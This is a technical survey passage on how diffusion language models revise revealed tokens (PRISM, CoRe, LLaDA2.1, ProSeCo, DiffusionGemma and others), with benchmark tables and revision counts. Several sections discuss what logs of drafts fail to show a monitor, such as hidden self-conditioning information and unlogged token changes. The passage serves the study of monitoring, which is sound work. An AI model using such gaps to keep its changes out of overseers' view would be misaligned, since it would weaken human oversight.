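Kim and colleagues prove that the correct quality score is the unique minimum of the training loss. They do not prove that a head trained on limited data reaches this minimum, or that masking low-scoring words improves the finished text. In the basic version of the proof, the other visible words come from real text, but during generation the model writes them, so some may be wrong.

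In practice, Kim and colleagues filled several gaps at once to save compute. The loss still has a unique minimum, but the target becomes an average probability calculated with the other filled gaps hidden too, so the score reflects less context than the simple definition implies.

A correct word can also score low when many other words would fit. In "I ___ to school", "school" may score low because the sentence could name many other destinations. Kim and colleagues argue that redrawing such a word does no harm. They also suggest an extension that predicts the probabilities of all possible words. This could distinguish mistakes from words that have many plausible alternatives, but training would take more compute.

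A false statement can also get a high score. When a draft repeats the same wrong total, as in the earlier example with two 48s, both copies can score well because the head scores each one separately. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot fully capture reasoning errors.

### PRISM's results

On a Sudoku board with three wrong digits, the head gave low scores to those three cells and nearly 0.99 to the others. PRISM corrected 19 of 26 syntax errors in the programs that LLaDA-8B wrote for HumanEval. The next table compares the accuracy of three samplers on the two programming benchmarks at different numbers of sampling steps. All three ran on the same fine-tuned model.

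| Accuracy in % | HumanEval, 256 | HumanEval, 512 | HumanEval, 1,024 | MBPP, 256 | MBPP, 512 | MBPP, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 25.6 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 18.2 | 27.8 | 31.9 |
| ReMDM, random | 26.2 | 34.8 | 42.5 | 19.7 | 28.5 | 32.9 |
| PRISM | 28.0 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 21.8 | 29.1 | 32.3 |

PRISM beat the unrevised sampler in every comparison, by 0.4 to 6.1 points. But at 1,024 steps, random remasking did about as well as PRISM on HumanEval and slightly better on MBPP. Choosing the right words to remask seems to matter most when there are few steps. The pattern was stronger in a small model that wrote text without a prompt, where PRISM's MAUVE score was nearly five times ReMDM's with 128 steps (0.278) but only about a quarter higher with 1,024 steps (0.510).

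PRISM's sampler remasks the lowest-scoring words, up to a limit that does not depend on how many errors the draft contains. So while remasking is on, it can mask words even in a draft with no errors.

### BackPlay and NAVIRA change different parts of PRISM

PRISM trains both the model that writes the text and the scoring head. *BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains only the head, because its tests on a model with 1 billion parameters found that training both together could make the writing worse. It also trains the head on mistakes from much earlier drafts, while PRISM uses mistakes from only slightly earlier ones. For example, a word that the model predicted when 80% of a text was masked may be inserted into the same text with only 30% masked. The head learns to recognise words that seemed reasonable early on but don't fit the fuller text.

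BackPlay masks a word only if the word's estimated chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold, such as 75%, and it limits how many words it masks in each round. Even the word rated most likely to be wrong can therefore stay. The sampler also records which positions it masked recently and does not mask them again for a while. Without this rule, the head could keep rejecting a word that the model keeps writing back. On maths and code, Liu and colleagues report a better trade-off between speed and quality than the same model achieves without correction.

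*NAVIRA* (Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues, 2026) keeps PRISM's training but changes what happens after scoring. PRISM scores the draft and predicts new words in the same pass, so a word it is about to mask still influences the new words. NAVIRA masks the rejected words first and then predicts new ones from the cleaned draft, which requires a second pass.

NAVIRA also chooses the words to mask at random, with low-scoring words more likely to be chosen. Fomenko and colleagues found that always masking the lowest-scoring words masked the same positions repeatedly and could remove valid words because they were rare. In tests on a model with 170 million parameters, the second pass made the text more fluent than PRISM's for the same total number of passes. Random selection kept the text more varied, but at a fixed level of randomness it reduced fluency.

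### CoRe hides part of the draft

Zhai, Mollah and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, test revealed words without any extra training. Their method looks for words that the model would no longer choose with less of the surrounding text to rely on. In the main experiments, LLaDA-8B-Base filled 512 positions in 128 steps, and the sampler ran the test every eight steps during the middle half of the run:

1. It picks the 32 revealed tokens with the smallest gap between the model's two most probable words for the position.
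2. In a copy of the draft, it masks all 32 together and runs the model once.
3. It gives each hidden token an instability score of −log p, where p is the probability of the old token in this reduced draft.
4. It replaces the token with the highest score by the model's most probable word for that position in the reduced draft.

A hidden token with a probability of 0.9 has an instability of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has about 4.6. The schedule allows only eight tests, so CoRe changes at most eight words in a run. The masks exist only in the copy. On the canvas itself, the new word replaces the old one, which would appear in a log of the run as direct overwriting.

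In one programming task, the draft contained the invalid line "result = = []". CoRe changed the second equals sign to "list" at step 40, but the line stayed invalid until CoRe changed the brackets to "()" at step 48.

Zhai and colleagues also ran controls that used the extra computing in other ways.

| Accuracy in % | Passes | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 128 | 51.40 | 12.20 | 15.60 |
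| No revision, more steps | 136 | 52.08 | 12.80 | 15.40 |
| Revise random tokens | 136 | 51.55 | 13.41 | 16.60 |
| Revise tokens with the smallest gap | 136 | 51.33 | 13.41 | 17.40 |
| CoRe | 136 | 52.69 | 17.07 | 24.80 |

The gains of 9.2 points on MBPP and 4.9 on HumanEval were statistically significant, but the 1.3-point gain on GSM8K was not. Neither extra steps nor the other selection rules came close on code, so the benefit there seems to come from the test itself. Code suits this test because brackets and variable names have to match, whereas a sentence of reasoning can often continue in several ways. This sampler also writes four tokens per step, which lowers the baseline and leaves more room for improvement.

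*CoRe* chooses its 32 candidate tokens using the model's probabilities at revealed positions, which ordinary training does not make reliable. It may therefore never test a wrong word that has a high probability. Adding candidates doesn't simply solve this, since hiding 64 tokens instead of 32 lowered MBPP accuracy from 24.8% to 23.2%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that hiding 64 left too little context to judge even the valid words.

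*Targeted Remasking* objects on theoretical grounds that hiding part of a draft cannot add information about whether a word is correct, because the full draft already contains everything in the reduced one. That is true, but an imperfect model may not use all the information in the draft. Masking a revealed word puts the model in the situation it was trained for, so its answer can be better even with less context. Hiding many words together can also expose errors that support each other, such as the two 48s above, if both are among the candidates.

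*Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) tested CoRe on LLaDA2.1-mini, which was trained to correct its own text. The gain was 0.53 points, compared with 1.29 on the original model. Adapting CoRe to LLaDA2.1-mini may have contributed to the difference, since the model's blocks have only 32 positions and the test hid just four tokens at a time.

### Frequency-aware remasking follows changing guesses

The methods described so far evaluate words the model has already revealed. *Test-Time Scaling for Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Aware Remasking* (2026) instead counts how often the model's guess at a masked position changes from step to step. Despite its name, the method uses "remasking" in LLaDA's sense and does not mask revealed words again.

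A position's score is the number of changes in its guesses divided by the number of guesses, with the first guess counted as a change. Guesses of 12, 12, 15, 12 and 15 give a score of 4/5, and five guesses of 12 give 1/5. After a short warm-up in each block, the sampler looks for a group of positions with clearly higher scores than the rest. If nearly the same group stands out in two consecutive steps, the sampler reveals it first. Otherwise it follows the usual rule.

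This reverses the normal order, in which the model reveals its most certain words first. The normal order can lead every attempt to the same mistake. On a set of GSM8K questions that LLaDA had failed to solve in 100 attempts, the experimenters drew 32 new answers per question. For 45% of the questions, at least 24 of the 32 gave the same wrong answer. Revealing the unsettled positions first makes different attempts more likely to take different paths.

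The method runs only on questions that a faster sampler has failed to solve. With up to 60 attempts per question, it solved up to 7.33 percentage points more of MATH-500 on Dream, and 3.73 points more on LLaDA, than an existing method for distributing attempts. A question counted as solved if an outside judge accepted any attempt, so these figures don't measure single-answer accuracy. On Dream, a version that kept the usual order in the second stage did about as well, so most of that gain came from switching samplers rather than from counting changes. On HumanEval, counting changes added only about one point to that version's result at the largest budget.

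The reversed order matters more than these gains to someone reading drafts. Under the usual rule, an early word is one the model predicted with relatively high confidence. This method may instead place early words where the model's predictions changed most often, and the sampler will still never withdraw them.

### What different triggers tell a reader

A low PRISM score for a word may mean that the word is wrong, or that it is one of several that would do. For example, if a sampler masks "result" in a program's comment and the model writes "output" instead, the meaning doesn't change. A reader who treated every remasked word as a detected error would count many such harmless changes as errors.

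High instability in CoRe's test suggests that a word depends heavily on other words in the draft. A closing bracket, for example, may be correct and still become improbable when its opening bracket is hidden. The reader then needs to know which words the unstable word depends on, because changing one of them may mean it has to change too. If the draft later uses a different kind of opening bracket, the original closing bracket will no longer match.

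*CoDR* uses a third trigger, a change over time in the model's confidence in a word. Such a change suggests that the text written since the word appeared has made it more or less plausible. In the paper's experiments, this signal gave higher accuracy with less computation than masking the words with the lowest current confidence. Waiting until a different word became the model's top prediction was precise but produced very few revisions.

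A log that records only masks and new words does not distinguish between these cases. A monitor would also need the scores and the rule that turned them into revisions. The number of revisions also depends on the test. *CoDR* checks words in groups, and when it formed two groups at random instead of at regular intervals, the average number of remasked positions on GSM8K rose from 57.2 to 99.4. Accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.4%, so the additional revisions were not a sign that the sampler was finding more errors.

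## How do models replace words without masking them first?

Masking a doubtful word and then replacing it takes at least two steps. Some samplers instead overwrite the word directly, so a reader sees one complete phrase change into another. This requires useful predictions at positions that already contain a word, which ordinary masked training doesn't provide. Researchers have added this ability by training models on texts that contain wrong words, but they disagree about which wrong words to use.

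### LLaDA2.1 has one threshold for revealing and another for replacing

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, describe two models from Ant Group, the "mini" from earlier sections and a "flash" with 100 billion parameters. At each step, the model predicts the most probable token for every position in the current block, and the sampler applies two conditions:

- It reveals that token at a masked position if the token's probability exceeds the reveal threshold.
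- It replaces a visible token if the most probable token is a different one and has a probability above the edit threshold.

All other positions stay as they are. *Targeted Remasking* gives the recommended thresholds for careful work as 0.7 for revealing a masked position and 0.5 for editing a filled one, so the model needs less confidence to replace a word than to fill a masked position. For example, if its top token has a probability of 0.6, the model leaves a masked position masked but replaces a different word already in place.

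Taken literally, the published formula for the second condition also covers masked positions, since a mask always differs from the top token. The lower threshold would then make the higher one redundant. *Remask, Don't Replace* describes editing as a check on visible words outside the prompt, so the formula is presumably meant to cover only those.

The sampler works on a block until the block has no masks left and no replacement qualifies, then moves on. The finished block is normally final, but LLaDA2.1 has an option called Multiple Block Editing, which revises earlier blocks in light of newer ones. On ten benchmarks with the faster settings, this option raised the flash model's average score from 70.7 to 72.7 and lowered its speed from 5.8 to 5.1 tokens per pass. A reader therefore needs to know whether the option is on before treating finished blocks as final.

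Bie and colleagues trained the model on two tasks together. In one, it recovers masked words, as in ordinary training. In the other, it restores words that the training program has replaced with random ones, which trains its predictions at visible positions.

### What the speed and quality settings change

Because the sampler can repair mistakes, users can let it reveal words at lower confidence. "Speedy Mode" does this, while "Quality Mode" keeps the confidence threshold high. The table compares both modes with LLaDA2.0, the previous version, which has no editing. Scores are averages over 33 benchmarks.

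| | LLaDA2.0 | LLaDA2.1, speed | LLaDA2.1, quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, score | 72.43 | 72.34 | 73.54 |
| Flash, tokens per pass | 3.08 | 5.93 | 3.64 |
| Mini, score | 63.39 | 62.07 | 63.90 |
| Mini, tokens per pass | 2.60 | 5.34 | 3.12 |

Bie and colleagues explain the speed by arguing that a wrong word lowers the model's confidence at other positions, so fewer tokens pass the threshold and the run slows down. Correcting the word early avoids this. The comparison with LLaDA2.0 can't confirm that editing is responsible, because the training changed too. *Remask, Don't Replace* tests the effect of editing on accuracy more cleanly. On GSM8K, the mini model scored 86.6% with editing switched off and 89.5% with it on.

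The number of drafts depends a lot on the task. In Speedy Mode, the flash model wrote 13.8 tokens per pass on the programming benchmark HumanEval+ and 2.2 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A 32-token block therefore took between two and three passes on HumanEval+ and about 14 on IFEval. Someone monitoring code would have very few drafts of each block to read. Bie and colleagues warn that a very low reveal threshold produces rough drafts with repeated phrases, which editing only partly repairs, and they recommend Quality Mode for general chat.

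### Is it better to mask a doubtful word than to replace it?

Lin Yao, who wrote both *Targeted Remasking* and *Remask, Don't Replace*, finds three faults in direct editing and argues that LLaDA2.1 should turn doubtful words back into masks instead.

One fault is that the sampler can't remove a bad word until a substitute is probable enough, so a word the model rates as almost impossible can survive every round of editing. Yao gave LLaDA2.1-mini the sentence "He felt very purple." The model gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but it also gave "sad" only 0.12 and "happy" 0.11. No substitute reached the required 0.5, so "purple" stayed.

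A replacement also immediately becomes context for other words, even if it is wrong. In one run, the correct answer to a question was 857. The sampler had revealed only the "8" when the model assigned a probability of 0.64 to "6" in that position. The sampler made the change, and the answer became 657. When Yao had the sampler mask the "8" instead, the "5" and "7" appeared first, and the model then restored the "8" with a probability of 0.94.

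The last is that LLaDA2.1, like RemeDi, practises on random words, which are unlike its own plausible mistakes. Yao illustrated the difference with the sentence "I went to [X] and visited the [mask] Tower", changing only the word at X:

| Word at X | Model's prediction for the masked word |
|---|---|
| France | "Eiffel", 0.97 |
| A mask | "Eiffel", 0.82 |
| banana | "Eiffel", 0.33 |
| Japan | "Tokyo", 0.91 |

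If the intended word is "France", an error in training might be "banana", while an error the model makes when writing is more like "Japan". The random word made the model less certain, while the plausible one led it to a confident wrong answer. *Targeted Remasking* concludes that a mask is always a safe choice, but the same figures show a drawback, since a correct word helped more than a mask did. *Remask, Don't Replace* makes the weaker claim that the effect of a mask depends on the context and the model.

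Yao's alternative, token-to-mask refinement, needs no training. In its main version, the sampler remasks a visible word if the model gives that word a probability below 0.7. It remasks each position at most three times, and it remasks at most half of the eligible words in one step. *Remask, Don't Replace* tested how words are chosen separately from what is done to them. The table gives the accuracy of LLaDA2.1-mini on GSM8K.

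| How the sampler picks words | Replace them | Mask them |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.1's edit condition | 89.54 | 89.76 |
| Current word below 0.7 | 89.39 | 91.13 |
| CoRe's test, every 8 steps | 87.11 | 88.86 |
| CoRe's test, every 2 steps | 85.22 | 89.39 |

Masking did better in every row, but by only three of 1,319 problems in the first. LLaDA2.1's condition picks a word only when the model already favours a particular substitute, so the model probably writes that same substitute after masking. The clear gain over LLaDA2.1's own method came from both choosing words differently and masking them instead of replacing them directly. Random remasking reached 91.28% on the same test, but it took about five times as many passes as Yao's method.

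Token-to-mask refinement raised scores on 15 of 17 benchmarks, usually by less than two points, and used 2.0 to 3.1 times as many passes as editing. It barely changed the GSM8K scores of Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B-Base, neither of which was trained in correction.

The two papers disagree about where masking helps. On CMATH, a set of Chinese primary-school maths problems, masking raises the score by 5.92 points in *Targeted Remasking* and by 0.09 in *Remask, Don't Replace*. On HumanEval+, it lowers the score by 3 points in the first paper and raises it by 3.66 in the second. The papers used different masking settings, and their scores for ordinary editing differ widely. In *Targeted Remasking*, editing produced 194 errors on CMATH, and in 155 of them the reasoning was right but the printed answer was garbled, such as 188 for 18. In *Remask, Don't Replace*, editing produced only about 85 errors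 in total, so there was less to repair. Its editing scores are also closer to those that Bie and colleagues report, so its results are probably the better guide.

### ProSeCo trains a model on its own mistakes

If random errors are poor practice for real ones, the obvious remedy is to train on real ones. Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, do this with a method called ProSeCo, short for Progressive Self-Correction. Each round of training has two passes:

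1. The model fills masked positions in a real text, with the usual loss.
2. The program writes the model's most probable token into every position, which gives a complete text with the model's own errors. The model reads this text, and a second loss compares its prediction at every position with the original.

Suppose the original is "They sell fresh bread" and the program masks the first two words. The model may fill them separately and produce "She sell fresh bread". In the second pass, it takes this faulty sentence as input and learns to predict the original. The same network learns both tasks, but training requires more computation because of the second pass.

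The sampler alternates between revealing words and correcting them. To correct a draft, it fills all the gaps in a temporary copy with the model's guesses and runs the model on the full text one or more times. It then copies the final results back to the canvas, but only into positions that already showed a word, so the gaps remain. If a word changes in the temporary copy and then changes back, a log of the canvas contains neither change.

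Schiff and colleagues trained three versions of LLaDA-8B-Base on the same data. The first had ordinary training, the second was also trained on random wrong words, as LLaDA2.1 was, and the third was trained with ProSeCo.

| Accuracy in % | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.86 | 46.60 | 58.54 | 56.88 |
| Masks and random words | 89.01 | 48.52 | 64.02 | 56.88 |
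| ProSeCo training, no correction while writing | 91.36 | 51.98 | 69.51 | 57.41 |
| ProSeCo training, with correction | 92.19 | 55.06 | 72.56 | 69.31 |

ProSeCo outperformed training on random words in every column, which supports Yao's point about training. But much of the gain appears before the sampler corrects anything. On HumanEval, training alone added 11 points and correction another 3. On MBPP, however, training added half a point and correction almost 12. Schiff and colleagues suggest that training on faulty texts also makes the model better at writing when the visible context contains errors. Doubling the length of ordinary training did not close the gap.

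The correction procedure failed to fix errors when run on the model with ordinary training, so a sampler that permits overwriting is not enough to produce useful revisions. With a ProSeCo model, the sampler revealed four to eight tokens at a time and corrected the draft after every second step. It matched or beat the ordinary model writing one token at a time, with a quarter to half as many passes.

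### SCDD removes the detour through the mask

ProSeCo and LLaDA2.1 add correction to existing models. Two other methods build it into the noise process from the start of training. One of them, GIDD (von Rütte and colleagues, 2025), uses both masks and random words as noise, so the model learns to fill gaps and to replace wrong words. According to *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GIDD's reverse process can still turn a visible word back into a mask. Correcting a word this way takes two steps.

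Their own method, SCDD (Self-Correcting Discrete Diffusion), keeps both kinds of noise but removes that route. Two numbers describe the noise at time t: γ_t is the probability that a position is not masked, and ρ_t is the probability that an unmasked position still has its original word rather than a random one. With γ_t = 0.5 and ρ_t = 0.8, a 1,000-word text has on average 500 masks, 400 original words and 100 random ones.

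During noising, words can change into other words or into masks, but a mask never turns back into a word. As in standard masked diffusion, a position that has a word at the noisier time t must also have had a word at the cleaner time s, so the reverse step never masks it. But here the word at s may have been a different one, so the reverse step can replace it.

The formula for a direct correction resembles the one for revealing a word. If the original is known and the vocabulary is large, the reverse step almost always keeps a correct word and turns a wrong word into the right one with a probability of about (ρ_s − ρ_t)/(1 − ρ_t). With ρ_t = 0.8 and ρ_s = 0.9, that probability is 0.5. During generation, the model's prediction again replaces the unknown original.

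Such changes can come as late as the last step. In one run of 128 steps, the draft at step 127 still had nonsense in several places, including "The Lions haveulhu a report" and "in an COMM to ESPN's Scott". At step 128, these became "have received a report" and "in an email". Wang and colleagues report that SCDD produces more predictable text than earlier methods without losing variety, but they tested it only on models about the size of GPT-2, far smaller than LLaDA2.1.

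### DiffusionGemma starts with a canvas of random tokens

DiffusionGemma does not use masks. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind built it from Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active at a time. The same network serves as both encoder and decoder. The encoder reads the prompt and any finished text from left to right and stores the result, which the decoder uses as context while reading the current canvas of 256 positions in both directions.

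The first stage of training follows the usual scheme for masked models, except that random tokens replace the masks and the loss covers all 256 positions. The model therefore learns both to replace wrong tokens and to recognise correct ones, which gives the sampler usable probabilities at every position.

Generation takes at most 48 steps per canvas. In each step:

1. The model gives every position a probability for each of about 262,000 tokens.
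2. The sampler sharpens these probabilities, which makes likely tokens more likely, and measures the uncertainty at each position.
3. It checks whether the text has settled enough to stop.
4. If not, it draws a token for every position from the sharpened probabilities.
5. It accepts the drawn tokens at the most certain positions, up to a limit.
6. It puts a new random token in every other position.

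The last step re-noises both positions that have never had an accepted token and those that had one a moment ago.

### How does the sampler decide which tokens to accept?

The sampler measures the uncertainty at each position as entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over all the tokens that could fill it. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69, with natural logarithms, when two tokens are equally likely. The sampler goes through the positions from lowest entropy to highest. It accepts a position if the entropies of the positions *before* it in this order add up to no more than 0.1.

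Suppose a canvas has five positions. From one step to the next, the entropy at position 2 rises from 0.03 to 0.30 because new words nearby have made the model less certain of the token there.

| Position | Entropy, first step | Sum before it | Result | Entropy, next step | Sum before it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | accepted | 0.01 | 0 | accepted |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | accepted | 0.30 | 0.14 | re-noised |
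| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | accepted | 0.05 | 0.01 | accepted |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | accepted | 0.08 | 0.06 | accepted |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | re-noised | 0.50 | 0.44 | re-noised |

The sampler accepts four tokens in the first step and three in the next. It recomputes the accepted set at each step, regardless of what it accepted before, so position 2 loses its token as soon as it no longer fits within the limit.

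The sum leaves out the position's own entropy because the other entropies are enough to limit how strongly the tokens can depend on each other. Drawing dependent tokens separately can produce mismatches such as "She sell". The strength of the dependence equals the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy of all the tokens. The joint entropy is at least as large as the largest single entropy, so the dependence can't exceed the sum of the others. If the subject could equally be "They" or "She" and the verb equally "sell" or "sells", each position has an entropy of 0.69. The sampler can accept only one of them, and the model can adapt the other in the next step.

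The sampler therefore always accepts the position with the lowest entropy, however uncertain it is. The last position it accepts can also be quite uncertain, because its own entropy doesn't count. So acceptance doesn't guarantee that the model is highly confident in a particular word.

Re-noising a word doesn't mean that the model has rejected it. If only two tokens are plausible at position 2, an entropy of 0.30 corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the more likely one. A change at another position can also cause the sampler to re-noise a token. If position 3 had an entropy of 0.07 instead of 0.05 in the first step, the sum before position 4 would be 0.11, and the sampler would re-noise position 4 even though the model's prediction there was the same.

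An accepted position can also change its word without being re-noised, because the sampler draws a new token for it in every step. If only two tokens are possible at position 4, an entropy of 0.08 means the less likely one has about a 1.5% chance of being drawn. A log that records only which positions are accepted would not show this change, so it has to record the tokens as well.

The sharpening also gets stronger during a run, because its temperature falls evenly from 0.8 to 0.4 over the 48 steps. Where the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy after sharpening is about 0.23 in the first step and 0.03 in the last. The same prediction can therefore fail the test early in a run but pass it later. A typical run ends after about 12 steps, when the temperature is still about 0.71, so the change matters mainly in long runs.

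### Self-conditioning preserves what re-noising removes

A re-noised word disappears from the canvas, but information about it still reaches the model. After each step, the sampler computes a self-conditioning vector for every position. It averages the embeddings of all tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model), using the sharpened probabilities as weights. A small network processes the average, and the model receives the result with the canvas at the next step.

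At position 2 in the example, the canvas now shows a random token, but the average behind the vector still gives the favourite a weight of about 91%. When LLaDA masks a word, by contrast, the model's next prediction has no direct record of it. Random tokens may also be less disruptive here than "banana" was in Yao's test, because DiffusionGemma has a second source of information about the position and much more training with noise.

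A reader who looks only at the canvas misses this second source. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites studies by Engels and colleagues and by Asaria and colleagues as evidence that the vectors translate reliably into readable tokens. A fuller record of a draft would therefore include both the canvas and the model's probabilities at each position.

### When does DiffusionGemma stop revising?

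The sampler stops before step 48 if the average entropy over the canvas is at most 0.005 and the most probable token at every position is the same as in the previous step. It then returns the most probable token (the argmax) at each of the 256 positions, regardless of which tokens it had accepted.

An average entropy of 0.005 over 256 positions allows a total of 1.28, far above the 0.1 in the acceptance rule. Suppose the five positions from the example belong to a full canvas whose other 251 positions have zero entropy. In the second step, the total is 0.94 and the average about 0.0037. If no favourite has changed since the previous step, the sampler stops there and returns the favourite at every position, including 2 and 5. Position 5 may never have had an accepted token, so the finished text can contain words that are missing from a log of accepted tokens.

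The second stage of training affects how soon this happens. It uses complete runs that the model generates itself, rewarding good answers and teaching the model to reach them in fewer steps. On a science and a programming benchmark, this raised the average score by 10 points and the speed from 5 to almost 20 tokens per pass. It also lowered the model's entropy, which, according to the technical report, kept falling with further training after the reward had levelled off. The model became more certain and quicker to stop without a matching improvement in its answers, so low entropy in a draft is better evidence that the sampler will soon stop than that the text is correct.

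### What can no longer change?

While DiffusionGemma is working on a 256-token canvas, its sampler can still change any token. All the tokens become final when the sampler stops, because the finished canvas is then added to the prompt and the model can't change it.

The encoder reads from left to right, so later text can't change the stored representation of an earlier canvas either. If an earlier canvas contains a wrong total, the model can give the right total in later text but can't remove the wrong one, as in an autoregressive model.

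## How often are revealed words revised in practice?

Measuring how often a sampler changes revealed words requires logs of real runs, because the sampler's rules show only that it can change them. Few papers publish counts from such logs, and the published counts measure different things.

### Four ways to count revisions

Suppose a sampler writes "Both trains will not stop." on a canvas of six positions. In run A, it masks "trains" and restores it in the next step, then later masks and restores it again. In run B, it first reveals "soon" at position 4 and later overwrites it with "not". Neither run changes anything else.

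| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Revision events in the generation | 2 | 1 |
| Positions ever revised | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Generation had any revision | yes | yes |
| Net revisions | 0 | 1 |

Run A has twice as many revision events as Run B, yet every word in its drafts also appears in the final text. In Run B, a single event reversed the meaning of the sentence. The two middle measures do not distinguish the runs.

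Net revision matters most to someone reading drafts, because it compares the words shown in a draft with the finished text. It depends on which draft they read. In run B, a draft that shows "soon" has one net revision, but an earlier draft with position 4 still masked has none.

Even net revision can overstate how much the text changed when it compares tokens position by position. In one of several examples that Huang and colleagues give from RemeDi, the model inserted "again" before "bounces" by remasking the tokens "b" and "ounces" and writing them again further along. A comparison by position would count those tokens as changed, even though the word stayed in the text. In another example, RemeDi split the name "Mish" into "M" and "ish" to fill a spare position, which changed the tokens but not the text.

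Other revisions change the content. In a problem about remainders, RemeDi wrote "0" while its top prediction for the operator was a division sign. The operator became "mod", which gives the remainder, and RemeDi remasked the "0" and wrote "5". A useful count would list changes like this separately from split names.

### How often does DiffusionGemma withdraw a token?

Asaria and colleagues published a direct count for DiffusionGemma in June 2026. They attached a recorder to the function the sampler uses to accept tokens. At every call, the recorder logged which of the 256 positions the sampler accepted and how uncertain the model was there. It did not alter the model or the sampler's choices.

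The prompts covered six types of task: school maths problems, completing Python functions, writing short Python programs, factual questions with short answers, open-ended instructions, and output in a fixed format such as JSON. For each type, Asaria and colleagues ran 20 prompts with five random seeds, for a total of 600 generations. They kept the sampler's default settings.

Across the 600 generations, the sampler withdrew an acceptance 4,524 times. The mean was 7.5 withdrawals per generation and the median was 2. The sampler made no withdrawals in 220 generations and at least one in the other 380 (about 63%).

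The difference between the mean and the median shows how uneven the counts were. Of the 300 generations with the fewest withdrawals, 220 had none and the other 80 had at most two each, for a total of no more than 160. The remaining 300 generations therefore account for at least 96% of all withdrawals, about 15 each on average. An estimate of 7.5 withdrawals per generation would be too high for more than half of them and far too low for some.

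Run length probably explains part of this. The sampler called its acceptance function an average of 3.3 times for a factual question and 17.1 times for an open-ended instruction. A position can lose its acceptance only in a later call, so the factual questions offered few opportunities for withdrawal. The paper does not break the withdrawals down by task. The 63% describes an even mix of these six types, so a system that mostly writes long essays could have a very different rate.

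The withdrawals do not seem to affect the order in which the sampler first accepts tokens. Asaria and colleagues measured this order with a rank correlation, which is 1 for strict left-to-right acceptance and 0 when order and position are unrelated. For school maths, the correlation was 0.51 for all generations and 0.58 for those without withdrawals. For JSON, it was close to zero for both groups.

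### What does "returns to masked" mean here?

Asaria and colleagues define a withdrawal as an accepted position that "returns to masked". DiffusionGemma doesn't use masks, so the definition makes sense only if "masked" means "not accepted". A withdrawal is then a position that the sampler accepted at one call and re-noised at a later one.

This wording does not affect the count, because the recorder logged which positions the sampler accepted, regardless of the symbols shown on the canvas. But it does affect what a withdrawal means, because DiffusionGemma's sampler can re-noise a word that the model still favours, and self-conditioning preserves information about that word. A withdrawn word in DiffusionGemma may therefore be more likely to return than a remasked word in LLaDA, though no published count compares the two.

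### What the DiffusionGemma count leaves open

Asaria and colleagues do not report how many withdrawals changed the final word. The 4,524 withdrawals produced no net revisions if every withdrawn word came back, and 7.5 per generation if none did and each withdrawal was at a different position. The true number of revisions could be higher, because the sampler can also change a word at a position whose acceptance was never withdrawn.

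The count also gives only a rough limit on the share of positions ever revised. If each generation filled one canvas, there were 153,600 positions in total, and the withdrawals affected at most 2.9% of them. But much of a canvas may be padding after the end of the answer. A factual question took 3.3 calls with about 5.8 tokens of real content each, which suggests an answer of roughly 19 tokens. Two withdrawals in such an answer would be less than 1% of the canvas but more than 10% of the text a person reads. Asaria and colleagues exclude padding from their statistics on order, but do not say whether the withdrawal count does too.

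The evidence comes from one version of one model, run five times on each of 120 prompts. Runs of the same prompt are likely to resemble each other, so the 600 generations carry less information than generations from 600 separate prompts would. The confidence intervals for the order results account for this, but the withdrawal counts have no intervals. Asaria and colleagues have not made the code and logs public, but offer them on request.

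### RemeDi remasks more on code and on harder problems

Huang and colleagues counted how often RemeDi remasked tokens in each block of 32. It did so most often on code from HumanEval, less often on maths from MATH-500 and least often on the general requests in AlpacaEval. They suggest that code has to follow strict syntax and a mathematical solution has to follow a formal structure, while an open-ended answer can continue in many ways. For MATH-500, they also give figures by difficulty:

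| Difficulty level | Remasks per block, mean | Standard deviation | Accuracy in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.13 | 9.54 | 86.04 |
| 2 | 8.91 | 7.29 | 80.21 |
| 3 | 10.13 | 8.64 | 64.48 |
| 4 | 13.91 | 11.44 | 50.00 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 11.12 | 19.25 |

The table only loosely supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that harder problems need more refinement. Accuracy falls by about 31 points from level 4 to level 5, while the rate of remasking hardly changes. The standard deviations are almost as large as the means, and at level 1 they are larger. Blocks at the same level therefore differ much more than the level averages do, so a high remasking count in one block is weak evidence that the problem is hard.

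The means also give the share of revealed tokens that the sampler later remasks. The sampler has to fill each remasked position again, so a block with 9.13 remasks takes 32 + 9.13 reveals, and the sampler remasks about 22% of the tokens it reveals. At level 5, the share is about 30%.

The risk in any single step is much smaller. RemeDi's evaluation runs add one visible token per step, so a block has no visible tokens before the first step, one before the second, and so on up to 31 before the last. That gives 496 opportunities to remask a token. RemeDi remasks a token in 1.8% of these cases at level 1 and 2.8% at level 5. These rates are close to the 2% per step that ReMDM used in its long runs, although RemeDi does not choose its tokens at random.

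These figures count revision events, as the DiffusionGemma figures do. RemeDi may write the same word again after remasking it, and Huang and colleagues do not report how often that happens.

### On LLaDA2.1, the count depends on the rule

Bie and colleagues report the speed and accuracy of direct editing in LLaDA2.1, but not the number of edits. *Targeted Remasking* gives a count for the mini model on 100 Chinese primary-school maths problems from CMATH. With Quality Mode settings, the sampler made an average of 12.4 edits per answer. Answers averaged about 334 tokens, so this is 3.7 edits per 100 tokens, or slightly more than one per block.

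Yao then replaced editing with remasking and tried 108 combinations of settings on the same problems. The settings controlled how easily the sampler remasked a token, how often it could remask the same position and what share of the text it could remask in one step.

| Rule | Revision events per answer | Accuracy in % |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 12.4 | 81 |
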